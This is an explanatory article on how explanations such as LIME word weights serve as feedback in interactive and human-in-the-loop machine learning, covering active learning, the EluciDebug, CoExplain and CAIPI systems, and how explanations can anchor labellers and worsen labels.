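# Explanations as feedback channels in interactive and human-in-the-loop machine learning

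## How an explanation becomes part of a training loop

In interactive machine learning, a person trains a model by giving input in small steps, seeing the effect on the model and adjusting the next input. Some of these systems show an explanation next to each prediction, such as a list of the words that pushed an email towards "spam". The person can accept the prediction, change it, or strike out a word that should not count, and the system retrains the model on the response before showing the next batch. The explanation therefore helps to produce the data from which the next version of the model learns. It can improve the model by letting people pass on knowledge that a category alone would not carry, but it can also make a wrong prediction look plausible, so the person accepts it and the mistake enters the training set.

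Research on explanations and research on interactive training developed largely separately. Teso, Alkan and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging explanations in interactive machine learning*, survey the work that combines the two. They argue that people who understand a model's logic give better feedback, and that uninformed feedback wastes effort and can damage the model. This is plausible, but experiments with people who receive AI advice have had mixed results.

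### Labels, classifiers and explanations

A classifier is a model that sorts items into categories. A label is the category that a person or a record assigns to an item, and training fits the classifier to labelled examples. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to sort messages from internet discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It correctly classified 94% of the messages they had held back from the same collection, but only 57.3% of 1,638 web pages about the same two subjects, which is not far above a coin toss.

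The classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those messages belong to the atheism group. A feature like this, which correlates with the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with it, is a confounder. Accuracy on held-out messages did not reveal the problem, because those messages had the same headers.

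Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME, a tool that works on any classifier, to expose the problem. LIME makes many copies of a message, each with some words removed at random, and runs every copy through the classifier. It then fits a simple linear formula g to the classifier's outputs f by minimising the sum, over all copies z, of π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))². The weight π(z) shrinks as a copy departs from the original, so the formula describes the classifier's behaviour only near this message. A cap on the number of words keeps the result readable. The person sees a handful of words, each with a number showing how far and in which direction it pushed the prediction. These numbers are called feature importance, and when drawn over an image they form a saliency map.

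LIME produces a local explanation, which describes why the model made one particular prediction. A global explanation summarises how the model behaves over all inputs. Schwalbe and Finzel (2021) make the same distinction in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. For the message classifier, a global explanation might be a ranked list of all its word weights, or a rule such as "if the message contains 'Posting', predict Atheism". People have to inspect local explanations one at a time, but global ones can hide detail. In *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021) report that a tool built on global explanations worked better against conspicuous faults, such as gender bias in an abusive-language detector, than against subtler ones.

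Labeling takes time and money, so in active learning the model chooses which items a person labels. Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, gave a simple argument for this approach. If one text in a thousand belongs to the category of interest and the budget allows 500 labels, a random sample will usually contain no texts from that category. Their alternative, uncertainty sampling, uses the budget to label the items about which the current classifier is least sure. With two categories, these are the items whose estimated probability is closest to 0.5.

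The experiment tested uncertainty sampling on 319,463 news headlines. Each run began with three examples of a category, followed by 249 rounds of labelling four headlines and training a new classifier. Uncertainty sampling cut the number of labels needed for a given level of performance by a factor of up to 500. The experiment provided no explanations, and a program, not a person, supplied the labels by looking them up in the news agency's own keywords, which makes it an early example of a simulated user.

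### The steps of the loop

Adding explanations to active learning gives a cycle of six steps. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) presents nearly the same sequence in pseudocode. The steps below use the message classifier as an example.

1. Select. The program takes a few messages from the unlabelled pool, say the ten with probabilities nearest 0.5.
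2. Predict. The current classifier assigns each one a category, for instance "Atheism" with probability 0.55.
3. Explain. A tool such as LIME computes which words produced that result and displays them.
4. Respond. A person confirms or changes the category and, if the interface allows it, corrects the explanation, perhaps by marking "Posting" as irrelevant.
5. Update. The program adds the response to the training data and fits the classifier again, or alters the classifier directly.
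6. Repeat. The new classifier produces new predictions and new explanations, until the labelling budget runs out or the results are good enough.

One pass through these steps is a training round. In explanatory interactive learning (XIL), people correct explanations as well as predictions, and the update uses both kinds of correction. For example, the CAIPI algorithm turns each corrected explanation into extra training examples.

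Ribeiro and colleagues ran a version of the loop with crowdworkers, retraining the classifier after each round. In the first round, ten workers with no background in machine learning each reviewed ten messages, with ten words highlighted in each, and marked words for deletion. The researchers then trained a new classifier for each worker, leaving out the words that worker had marked. Five more workers inspected each of those classifiers, which led to 50 new ones, and a last round produced 250. Accuracy on the outside web pages rose over the rounds, and each chain of corrections took under 11 minutes of human time. The workers had never seen the web pages, so they could not have tailored their deletions to them.

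The experiment has two limitations. Different people worked in each round, so nobody could adjust after seeing the effect of their own corrections. The experiment also compared two ways of choosing messages to explain (a varied, representative set did better than a random one), but did not compare explanations with no explanations.

### How the loop differs from one-off diagnosis

The same tool can instead serve for one-off diagnosis, in which a person uses an explanation to inspect a finished model and the response does not go back into training. Ribeiro and colleagues did this in a second experiment. They deliberately trained a bad image classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students, first alone and then with explanations that highlighted the snow. The number who trusted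 the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who named snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

Evidence from diagnosis does not automatically carry over to the loop, because in the loop the response becomes training data. A labeller who accepts a wrong prediction passes the error to the next classifier, whereas a student who misread the snow explanation would only have been wrong about one classifier. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about pre-annotation, the common practice of having people review labels that an AI system has suggested. The experiment had 2,784 participants, but the researchers staged the suggestions and trained no model on the results, so they give the passing on of errors as a reason to care about the problem but did not measure it.

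The model also changes between rounds, and its explanations change with it. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni see this as an advantage because people can fix the major faults first and the finer ones later. They also warn that corrections that each improve a single prediction can add up to a worse model overall. Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2026), who propose a design for explanation software called *X-SYS*, describe a practitioner who compares cases in a medical model and cannot trace which version of the model produced the bad ones. They argue that ordinary explanation toolkits can suffice for a single inspection, but that recurring use requires a record of model versions. Experimenters also need this record because a person who learned in round one that the model relies on "Posting" may still believe it in round five, when the model no longer does.

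Someone diagnosing a finished model can choose which items to examine or ask for a representative set. In a training loop, the machine often chooses the items, though Teso and colleagues note that some systems leave the choice to the user. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), for example, describes a user study in which people taught a robot to move a mug while keeping it upright and away from a laptop and a person. The program generated ten preference questions per task, and the study tested whether explanations could guide people's answers and so improve what the robot learned. When an algorithm picks questions for their value to training, people see explanations from an unrepresentative part of the model's behaviour and may form a distorted idea of the whole.

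Finally, the model may be trained to produce particular explanations. In many XIL methods, the training objective penalises both wrong predictions and explanations that differ from the person's correction. Friedrich and colleagues tested six methods on data that included images of handwritten digits with an added square that revealed the correct label. They retrained the networks but simulated the corrections, using masks that marked the square exactly. One method applied the penalty to a type of saliency map that measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel. On that type of map, the score for attention to the square fell from 23.1% to zero. On LIME's explanations of the same retrained network, it fell only from 59.8% to 32.1%. Accuracy on clean images recovered from 78.9% to 98.8%, so the correction had worked. But LIME's explanations still showed attention to the square, and a person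 who saw only the saliency map in the next round would have concluded that nothing was left to fix.

### What people can send back

The design of an explanation largely determines what kind of response people can give. Teso and colleagues sort systems by what people can change and how the model incorporates the change. The table illustrates the main kinds using the message classifier.

| Kind of feedback | What the person does | What the system can do with it |
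|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | Confirms or refuses "Atheism" | Keep the label, or discard it |
| Relabel | Changes "Atheism" to "Christianity" | Add the corrected message to the training data |
| Mark a feature irrelevant | Strikes out "Posting" | Delete the word from the data, add altered copies of the message, or penalise reliance on the word |
| Reweight | Lowers the importance of "Posting" | Write the new weight into the model |
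| Edit a rule or instruction | Rewrites "if 'Posting', then Atheism" | Generate examples that follow the new rule, or apply the rule to the model's outputs |

With a language model, the user may edit a written instruction instead of a formal rule. When a system explains a prediction by showing the training examples that influenced it, the useful feedback is often a correction to an existing label.

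Accepting or relabelling predictions can correct a model only when a prediction is wrong, as Friedrich and colleagues point out. Suppose a classifier files a message under "Atheism" because its header contains the word "Posting", and the message really is about atheism. The person confirms the label, which adds one more example in which "Posting" goes with "Atheism". The best argument for showing explanations to labellers is that they can then notice when a correct prediction rests on a wrong reason.

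Feedback that is richer than labels can go wrong in more ways. In the studies that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni review, people who see explanations generally want to give more than labels and readily do so. But they tend to react only to the few features that surprise them most, and lay people are poor at setting weights to particular values. Teso and colleagues add that a correction carries more information than a label, so noise in it can do more damage. The explanation itself may also be wrong. If LIME highlights a word that the classifier does not rely on, a person who strikes it out is correcting an error in the explanation, not in the classifier, which learns nothing useful.

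An improvement in the model is weak evidence that the feedback was good. When Friedrich and colleagues gave one of their methods arbitrary masks instead of correct ones, accuracy on the digit images rose by 17.8 percentage points, compared with 18.2 for correct masks. The content of the corrections hardly mattered for that method on those images. With a different method, accuracy fell by 22.1 points under arbitrary masks.

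### When an explanation makes the labels worse

Anchoring is the pull of a shown prediction or explanation on a reviewer's own judgement. Over-reliance is accepting the model's output when it is wrong. Anchoring draws people towards the shown answer whether or not it is correct, so it can cause over-reliance but also reduce needless changes to correct predictions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports anchoring among crowdworkers who labelled deliberately ambiguous material with suggestions from a language model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) lists explanations among the standard ways to reduce over-reliance, on the theory that people who understand a system know when to doubt it.

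Whether the labels get better or worse depends on three quantities. Let e be the model's error rate on the items shown. Let a be the chance that a person accepts a wrong prediction, and b the chance that a person overrules a right one (Beck and colleagues call these mistakes undercorrection and overcorrection). With two categories, overruling a wrong prediction always gives the right label, and the share of wrong labels is

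label error = e·a + (1 − e)·b.

In this illustration with assumed numbers, people who see no explanation accept 30% of the model's errors (a = 0.3) and overrule 10% of its correct predictions (b = 0.1). With an explanation, they go along with the model more often, so a rises to 0.45 and b falls to 0.05. The table counts wrong labels per 100 items, listing accepted model errors first and overruled correct predictions second.

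| Model's error rate on the items shown (e) | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 12 + 6 = 18 | 18 + 3 = 21 |
| 0.25 | 7.5 + 7.5 = 15 | 11.25 + 3.75 = 15 |
| 0.2 | 6 + 8 = 14 | 9 + 4 = 13 |

The same explanation, with the same effect on people, raises the label error from 0.18 to 0.21 when the model is wrong on 40% of the items and lowers it from 0.14 to 0.13 when the model is wrong on 20%. If the model is wrong on a fraction e of the items, the explanation adds 0.15·e in accepted errors and removes 0.05·(1 − e) in needless changes. The two are equal when 0.20·e = 0.05, or e = 0.25. In general, an explanation that raises the rate at which people accept wrong predictions by Δa and lowers the rate at which they change correct ones by Δb increases the label error whenever e exceeds Δb / (Δa + Δb).

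Uncertainty sampling tends to show people items on which the classifier's error rate is above the break-even rate of 0.25. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate, it is right on 60% of the items to which it gives a probability of 0.6, and wrong on nearly half of the items near 0.5, which are the ones uncertainty sampling selects. The break-even rate corresponds to a probability of 0.75, and a typical batch is well below that. Lewis and Gale compare the method to training on misclassified examples, except that the classifier's own uncertainty is used to guess which ones they are. Further training may not help, because the method keeps selecting the items that are still uncertain, even as the error rate over the whole pool falls. For example, a classifier that is wrong on 5% of all messages may be wrong on 40% of those selected for a person.

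This is only a tendency. Probability estimates are often inaccurate, and Lewis and Gale had to correct those of their own classifier. The values of a and b may also change as items get harder for the model, since a message that is hard to classify from word counts may be obvious to a reader.

The explanation also changes the kind of error, which the total does not show. At e = 0.2, it reduces wrong labels from 14 to 13 but raises accepted model errors from 6 to 9. Retraining on those nine labels reinforces the classifier's existing mistakes, whereas stray human errors are more likely to cancel out. The classifier could therefore learn less from the labels even though they are slightly cleaner. Agreement with the model is also an unreliable guide to label quality. At e = 0.4, people accept the model's prediction on 66 items in 100 without the explanation and on 75 with it, while the labels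 get worse. Beck and colleagues raise the related worry that agreement between annotators can look high simply because everyone saw the same suggestion.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) found a shift in this direction in an experiment where 240 people judged used-car prices with AI advice that was wrong a quarter of the time. Explanations made participants more inclined to follow the advice, whether or not it was correct, but their decisions became more accurate overall. In the formula, a rose and b fell, and at e = 0.25 the fall in b outweighed the rise in a.

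Under the assumed numbers, explanations only break even at that error rate, so the real explanations did somewhat better. However, the result comes from one-off decisions, with no retraining and no algorithm picking the difficult cases. Mishra and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong advice. In the formula, the outcome depends on the ratio between those two increases, and a gain in accuracy at a single error rate only sets a limit on that ratio. Here the gain implies a break-even point above 0.25, so it is unclear whether the same explanations would help or hurt in a batch with e = 0.4.

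The work an interface demands can also affect the feedback people give. In an experiment by Beck and colleagues, participants extracted greenhouse-gas figures from company reports with suggested answers on the screen. Those who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error were more likely to let wrong suggestions stand. Explanatory interfaces often make disagreeing more work in the same way, since accepting takes one click, while disagreeing means choosing another label and then marking the words at fault.

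None of this can show up with a simulated user that always returns the true label, because a, b and the label error are then all zero at every value of e, whatever explanation is on the screen. Of the 15 studies that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni reviewed in 2021, ten used real people, four used simulation and one did not report which. Simulation is fast and cheap, and it can show whether an update method uses correct feedback properly, but it cannot detect an explanation that misleads the person reading it.

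## EluciDebug: users edit the word weights of a message classifier

EluciDebug is a prototype that looks like an email program and sorts messages into two folders. It lists the words behind its predictions, and users can add words, delete them or drag a bar to change how much each one counts. These edits change the classifier immediately. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) tested the prototype with users in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*. They call the approach explanatory debugging because users correct the classifier by editing its explanations.

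### What people want to change

EluciDebug's design grew out of experiments on what feedback people would give a classifier if they could give any kind. Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2009), in *Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems*, gave 13 students pens and printed emails from the archive of the energy company Enron. Each printout showed the folder a program had chosen and one of three kinds of explanation: a rule, a list of keywords or a similar earlier email. Most students found the rules easiest to understand, and only a few figured out how the similarity explanations worked.

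Of the students' 331 suggestions, 53% asked the program to use different words, and 12% asked it to give a word more or less weight. Others asked it to read the text differently (10%), combine words (5%) or use relations between messages, such as replies (4%). *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning*, by Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues, gives an example that helps explain why word choice came first. The program files a chatty email under "Personal" because of the words "ill", "love", "better", "things" and "god". The "ill" seems to be "I'll" without its apostrophe.

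Stumpf and colleagues fed the students' comments on words to a classifier only after the students had finished working, and they tried two methods. The first turned the comments into constraints on the word weights. For feedback on keyword explanations, this lowered accuracy by about 5% compared with using only the students' corrected folders. Many students had proposed words that the classifier already relied on, such as "enron" for the Enron News folder, and some constraints forced its weights to poor values. The second method used each student's chosen words as a separate, simpler classifier, which sorted unlabelled emails for the main one to learn from. This raised accuracy for 11 of the 13 students.

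*Integrating Rich User Feedback into Intelligent User Interfaces* (Stumpf, Sullivan and colleagues, 2008) put a version of the more successful method into a working email program. People could add keywords, remove them or raise their weight, and the predictions changed as they worked. The classifier with keyword feedback was more accurate than one given only correct folder labels for 60% of the 30 participants whose logs survived, but the change in accuracy ranged from a gain of 54% to a loss of 46%. The participants were also unreliable labellers, choosing the same folder as the email's original owner only 64.2% of the time.

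### How an edit enters the formula

EluciDebug uses naive Bayes, a classifier that estimates the probability of each folder c given a message d:

Pr(c | d) = Pr(c) · Pr(d | c) / Pr(d)

Pr(c) is the folder's share of the training messages. Pr(d) is the same for both folders, so it only scales the result. The classifier obtains Pr(d | c) by multiplying the probabilities of the words in the message, as if each word occurred independently of the others:

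Pr(d | c) = ∏ₙ Pr(wₙ | c)^fₙ

Here fₙ is the number of times word n appears in the message. The probability of each word comes from counts:

Pr(wₙ | c) = (pₙc + Fₙc) / (Σₓ pₓc + Σₓ Fₓc)

Fₙc is the number of times the word occurs in the folder's training messages. The smoothing term pₙc adds imaginary occurrences, usually one, so that a word missing from a folder does not reduce the whole product to zero. Dragging a word's bar upwards raises pₙc, which has the same effect as adding more occurrences of the word to that folder's training messages.

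In an invented example, each folder holds five training messages and the classifier tracks ten words. Those words occur 30 times in total in each folder, and smoothing adds ten imaginary occurrences, so the denominator is 40. "Ice" occurs once in Hockey and never in Baseball, while "season" occurs once in Hockey and five times in Baseball. A new message about hockey contains both words once, and the classifier files it under Baseball. The user drags the Hockey bar for "ice" upwards, which raises its smoothing term from 1 to 5.

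| | Baseball | Hockey before the edit | Hockey after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "ice" | 1/40 = 0.025 | 2/40 = 0.050 | 6/44 = 0.136 |
| Probability of "season" | 6/40 = 0.150 | 2/40 = 0.050 | 2/44 = 0.045 |
| Product | 0.00375 | 0.00250 | 0.00620 |
| Probability that the message belongs in Hockey | | 40% | 62% |

Before the edit, a panel headed "Why" shows "season" in large green letters, for Baseball, and "ice" in smaller blue letters, for Hockey. The size reflects the ratio between a word's probabilities in the two folders, here 3 for "season" and 2 for "ice". Below the words, a bar chart compares the sizes of the folders, and the last part of the panel combines the word evidence and folder sizes into the classifier's confidence. The user makes the change in another panel, "Important words", which lists every word the classifier tracks. The message then moves to Hockey.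 The edit also raises the Hockey total from 40 to 44, which makes every other tracked word slightly less probable in that folder.

A fixed smoothing term would matter less as the user labelled more messages and the real counts grew. EluciDebug therefore recalculates the term to keep its ratio to the real count constant. If new labels raise the count of "ice" in Hockey from 1 to 3, the smoothing term goes from 5 to 15. This approach requires a model that keeps a separate number for each word. Models without weights that a person can edit need other methods, such as CAIPI.

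### The design principles

Kulesza and colleagues derived seven principles from earlier studies, three for the explanations and four for the corrections.

| Principle | Reason | In EluciDebug |
|---|---|---|
| Be sound: do not describe the model as simpler than it is | People who understand a model better control it better, and they tend to ignore explanations they distrust | The word sizes come from the classifier's own probabilities |
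| Be complete: leave out nothing important | People understood an earlier system best when they could see all its information and how it used it | The panels show every tracked word, the folder sizes and the confidence |
| Don't overwhelm | People lose interest, or cannot find the feature they need to change | The classifier starts with only ten words |
| Be actionable | People ignore an explanation if they see no benefit in reading it | The list of words is also the place to edit them |
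| Be reversible | A correction can make predictions worse, and an easy way back encourages people to experiment | Unlimited undo |
| Always honour feedback | People stop correcting a system that seems to disregard them | Edits keep their relative strength as labels accumulate |
| Show incremental changes | People learn from the effect of each edit, which may be small | Arrows mark rises and falls, and a grey background marks messages whose predicted folder has changed |

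A complete explanation can overwhelm users, since an ordinary text classifier may use thousands of words. Kulesza and colleagues therefore made the model smaller instead of abridging the explanation. EluciDebug starts with the ten words that best separate the two folders, and in their preliminary tests, using up to 50 words did not improve the classifier. The small number of words mattered a great deal in the user study.

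### What the user study found

Kulesza and colleagues recruited 77 people, none with more than an introductory programming course. Everyone had 30 minutes to make the classifier's predictions as accurate as possible. They started with five labelled messages about hockey and five about baseball, and had 1,185 unlabelled messages to draw on. Forty used EluciDebug, and the other 37 used a version without explanations or word editing, so they could only label messages.

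The table gives averages per person. The F1 score combines precision (the share of messages filed under a topic that belong there) with recall (the share of the topic's messages that the classifier finds). A perfect score is 1.

| | Labels only | EluciDebug |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
| Words added, removed and adjusted | not available | 34.5, 8.2 and 18.3 |
| F1 gain per action | 0.16% | 0.34% |
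| Final F1, classifier used in the session | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Final F1, retrained on all words | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Understanding score, out of 24 | 10.4 | 15.8 |

With the classifier that people used, EluciDebug performed better after about 108 actions than the labels-only version did after 182. Its users also rated it more helpful and did not report a heavier workload. When Kulesza and colleagues compared the groups after equal numbers of actions, the labels-only group was never ahead.

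The labels-only group did better than the EluciDebug group once the classifier could use every word. After the sessions, Kulesza and colleagues retrained each person's classifier on all the words in the messages that person had labelled, leaving out the EluciDebug group's word edits. The labels-only group's score rose from 0.77 to 0.94. The ten-word limit, which kept the explanation readable, had therefore lowered that group's score by 0.17, about twice EluciDebug's lead over it. The EluciDebug group's score rose only from 0.85 to 0.87, so its classifiers did slightly better with neither the word limit nor the edits, about 61 per person, than with both.

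Word editing is therefore most attractive when labels are scarce. Where labelling is quick, Kulesza and colleagues recommend combining edits with labels. They warn that the editing tools may draw people away from labelling; three EluciDebug users labelled no messages.

To measure understanding, the researchers showed people three short training messages about swimming and tennis and asked how the classifier would sort twelve others, and why. Most of the EluciDebug users' advantage came from words with no obvious link to a topic, on which they scored 6.8 out of 8 and the other group scored 2.8. However, only the EluciDebug users' test sheet listed important words, so some of the difference may come from reading that list. Neither group understood the effect of folder size. EluciDebug users scored 1.8 out of 8 on it, although the "Why" panel had shown them this effect for every message they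 opened.

People with higher understanding scores tended to have better classifiers, but the correlation was weak (0.28). Because EluciDebug added explanations and word editing together, the study cannot separate the benefit of understanding the classifier from the benefit of having more ways to change it.

### How fixing one error can cause others

An edit for one message applies to every message that contains the word. In the example above, another message might be about a pitcher who puts ice on his shoulder before the season. It contains the same two tracked words, so it gets the same score. The classifier had correctly filed it under Baseball, but the edit moves it to Hockey. EluciDebug marks the change in grey, but the user has to open the message to find out that the new folder is wrong.

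In *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) tested whether a series of decisions about single words improves a model. Their 25 participants, who had experience with machine learning, worked on a real classifier of film reviews trained on 400 examples. For each of 56 words, they saw extracts containing the word and the classifier's F1 scores on 100 other reviews when it used the word and when it didn't. They then decided whether to keep the word, and the program retrained the classifier before showing the next one.

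The average F1 score rose from 0.767 to 0.807 on those 100 reviews but fell from 0.774 to 0.763 on 2,500 reviews that played no part in the decisions. The edits overfit the smaller set, in which a few unusual reviews can make a word look harmful even though deleting it doesn't help on other reviews. The fall was too small to distinguish from chance, so the experiment is better evidence that the editing failed to help on new reviews than that it made the classifier worse.

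Participants deleted 28 words on average, although the scores supported deleting only about half of them. In a companion experiment with 100 crowdworkers, Wu and colleagues used made-up scores and no trained model. In both groups, how positive or negative a word sounded affected the decision about three times as strongly as its score did.

Wu and colleagues then ran 97,200 simulations in which a program made the decisions. Editing helped on average with 500 examples and hurt with 5,000. EluciDebug's users started with ten, where edits have the best chance of helping. One simulated strategy repaired documents in order, starting with the worst-classified. Wu and colleagues expected it to do the most harm, but it did not differ significantly from strategies that went through the words in order. The pitcher example shows a real mechanism, but these simulations provide no evidence that chasing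 individual errors is worse than other ways of editing words.

None of this tests EluciDebug directly. Wu's participants could only keep or drop a word, and they saw no explanation of any prediction. But Wu and colleagues criticise EluciDebug for giving users no separate set of messages on which to check their edits, so nothing warns them when an improvement does not carry over to other messages. They also suggest treating edits as uncertain suggestions, which conflicts with the principle of always honouring feedback. Because EluciDebug rescales the smoothing term, labelling more hockey messages does not dilute a mistaken edit to a hockey word, and the user has to notice the mistake and undo it. Treating edits less strictly may not help either, since accuracy barely changed when Stumpf and colleagues loosened their constraints.

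### Editing a rule together with the system

*Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents CoExplain, a more recent system in which the program can also propose changes to the explanation. CoExplain works on data in tables, such as a person's age, education and weekly working hours. Its explanation is a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no tests that ends in a prediction. The tree is a global explanation, so people can see all the rules while they edit one, instead of adjusting one word's weight while looking at one message.

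CoExplain's underlying model is a neural network. To explain the network, CoExplain fits a tree to its predictions. When a person rewrites the tree, CoExplain builds a network with the same logic. Each test, such as "age ≥ 40", becomes a pair of units, one for yes and one for no, with the cut-off stored as a constant in each. If a branch requires two tests with outputs p and q, the next layer computes max(0, p + q − 1), which equals 1 only when both tests succeed. The last layer adds the outputs of branches that lead to the same prediction and caps the sum at 1.

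Because the person's rule is now a network, ordinary training can improve it. The user can ask for new cut-offs only, in which case training leaves everything else fixed, or for a new structure as well. Training minimises

L = L_data + λ_b · L_behaviour + λ_t · L_topology

The first term penalises wrong predictions on the training data. L_behaviour penalises predictions that differ from those of the user's tree, and L_topology penalises changes to its structure. The user sets λ_b and λ_t with two sliders to control how far the program may depart from the original. CoExplain turns the result back into a tree and shows it beside the user's own, and the user can accept all or part of it.

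Chen and colleagues chose this division of labour after watching 14 students write rules by hand. Most students preferred rules that matched their own reasoning, even when a rule supplied by the researchers was more accurate, but they did not know where to set the cut-offs. The approach needs inputs with named attributes, so it does not apply directly to images or free text. For text, the tool PromptingSheet lets people revise a labelling prompt instead.

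The main study had 43 participants from a university, who predicted incomes, house prices and heart disease. Chen and colleagues split each dataset into two parts with different patterns so that participants and the model would disagree. They trained the initial model on one part and derived a "guideline rule" from the other, which they gave to participants as background knowledge. Fifteen participants could only read the model's tree, 14 could edit it by hand, and 14 used CoExplain. Edits by the last two groups changed the model.

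| | Read only | Edit by hand | CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the model's original kind of data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Accuracy on the kind of data behind the guideline | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Number of edits | none | 14.05 | 9.00 |
| Minutes spent editing | none | 7.18 | 3.36 |

Editing by hand moved the model towards the guideline but lowered its performance on its original data by 19 percentage points. CoExplain recovered about half of that loss and took less than half the time. The averages on the guideline data differed widely between interfaces, but the interface's overall effect on them was not statistically significant. Participants had also received the guideline rule at the start, so the gain shows only that they could pass on a good rule they had been given.

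Both editing groups predicted the model's decisions better than readers did. On heart disease, with the tree in view, they were right 93% to 94% of the time, compared with 74% for readers. One participant said, "I know the rule well because I created it." The difference is partly to be expected, since the editors were predicting a model built from rules they had written.

CoExplain's users accepted 89.74% of the program's proposed edits. The proposals may have been good, or the users may have relied on them too much. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this risk and the opposite risk that overconfident people write bad rules into the model.

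Chen and colleagues also compared editing with labelling, using a simulated user that labelled heart-disease cases according to the guideline rule. The model needed 148 labels to match the average CoExplain result. At an assumed 6.6 seconds per label, labelling would take about 16 minutes, compared with 3.36 minutes for editing. But in the EluciDebug study, people who spent half an hour only labelling ended up with the better classifier once it could use all the words. This could be because Chen's participants only had to enter a short, ready-made rule over four attributes, whereas nobody gave EluciDebug's users a list of the words that separate hockey from baseball.

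## CAIPI: corrected explanations turned into new training examples

CAIPI converts a person's correction into extra training examples and trains the classifier on them in the ordinary way, so it does not depend on editable word weights or named attributes, as EluciDebug and CoExplain do. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso and Kersting, 2019) introduced both the algorithm and the XIL framework it belongs to. CAIPI is named after caipirinhas, which contain lime, because it uses LIME to produce its explanations.

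CAIPI addresses a gap in ordinary active learning, where a label cannot correct a model that makes the right prediction based on an irrelevant feature, such as a message header. Teso and Kersting call this case "right for the wrong reasons" and define a separate kind of feedback for it.

### The algorithm

CAIPI starts with a small set of labelled examples L, a large pool of unlabelled items U and a limit on the number of rounds.

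1. Fit a classifier f to L.
2. Choose an item x from U, usually one on which f is unsure.
3. Compute the prediction f(x).
4. Run LIME on that prediction to get weights for a few components of the item, such as words or patches of similar pixels.
5. Show the person the item, the prediction and the explanation. Collect a label y and a correction C, which is the set of components that have a weight in the explanation but that the person considers irrelevant.
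6. For each component in C, make c counterexamples. Each is a copy of x with that component changed and the label kept.
7. Move x from U to L with its label, add the counterexamples to L, and fit f again. Return to step 2 until the rounds run out or the classifier is good enough.

CAIPI can create a counterexample by replacing the marked component with a random value, a chosen alternative or a value from another training example of the same category. If the person marks three words and c, the number of counterexamples per marked word, is 5, one correction adds 15 examples.

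LIME fits its simple formula to random variations of the item, so two runs on the same prediction can highlight different components. Teso and Kersting ran LIME ten times per prediction and kept the components that appeared most often.

What the person has to do depends on the outcome:

| Outcome | What the person does | What CAIPI adds to the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Right for the right reasons | Confirms the prediction | The item and its label |
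| Right for the wrong reasons | Confirms the prediction and marks the irrelevant components | The item, its label and the counterexamples |
| Wrong | Supplies the correct label | The item and the corrected label |

When the prediction is wrong, Teso and Kersting assume that the explanation must be wrong too, but they don't ask the person to correct it.

### Why the weight on an irrelevant word shrinks

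Suppose a classifier sorts messages into "Atheism" and "Christianity" using only the words "atheist" and "Posting". In this invented example, each word counts as +1 if the message contains it and −1 if it doesn't. The classifier computes

score = w₁ · atheist + w₂ · Posting

and predicts "Atheism" if the score is positive. Training finds the smallest weights (the lowest w₁² + w₂²) that give every atheism message a score of at least 1 and every Christianity message a score of at most −1. A classifier trained this way is a support vector machine.

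In the training data, every atheism message contains both words and every Christianity message contains neither. The only requirement is therefore w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1, and the smallest weights that meet it are 0.5 each.

A new message contains both "Posting" and "atheist", and the classifier correctly predicts "Atheism" with a score of 1. LIME tests copies of the message with words removed. Removing either word alone lowers the score to 0, and removing both lowers it to −1, so the explanation gives the two words equal importance.

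If the person only confirms the label, the training data gain another message with both words, and the weights stay the same. If the person strikes out "Posting", CAIPI adds a copy without that word, still labelled "Atheism". The copy adds the requirement w₁ − w₂ ≥ 1, and the smallest weights that meet both requirements are w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.

| What the person does | Weight on "atheist" | Weight on "Posting" |
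|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Confirms the label | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Strikes out "Posting" | 1 | 0 |
| Strikes out "atheist" by mistake | 0 | 1 |

Teso and Kersting give the general argument. If two examples differ only in the marked word and both have exactly the minimum score, subtracting one score from the other leaves the word's weight times the difference in the word's value. This product must be zero, so the weight must be zero. Examples that score above the minimum do not affect the weights. With thousands of words and messages, counterexamples therefore push the weight towards zero but do not guarantee that it reaches zero.

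### How a correction can fail

CAIPI assumes that the label stays correct when the marked component changes. If the person mistakenly marks a word that matters, the counterexamples teach the classifier to ignore it. In the last row of the table, this leaves the classifier relying entirely on "Posting". Teso and Kersting suggest giving counterexamples less weight in training when non-experts supply them, but they did not test this.

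Correlated features cause a different problem. Suppose the headers always contain "Host" as well as "Posting", and the classifier starts with a weight of one third on each of "atheist", "Posting" and "Host". If the person strikes out only "Posting", its weight falls to zero, but the weights on "atheist" and "Host" rise to 0.5. The classifier now relies on "Host" more than before, and removing that word takes another correction. The person can make that correction only if "Host" appears in an explanation, and LIME shows a limited number of words.

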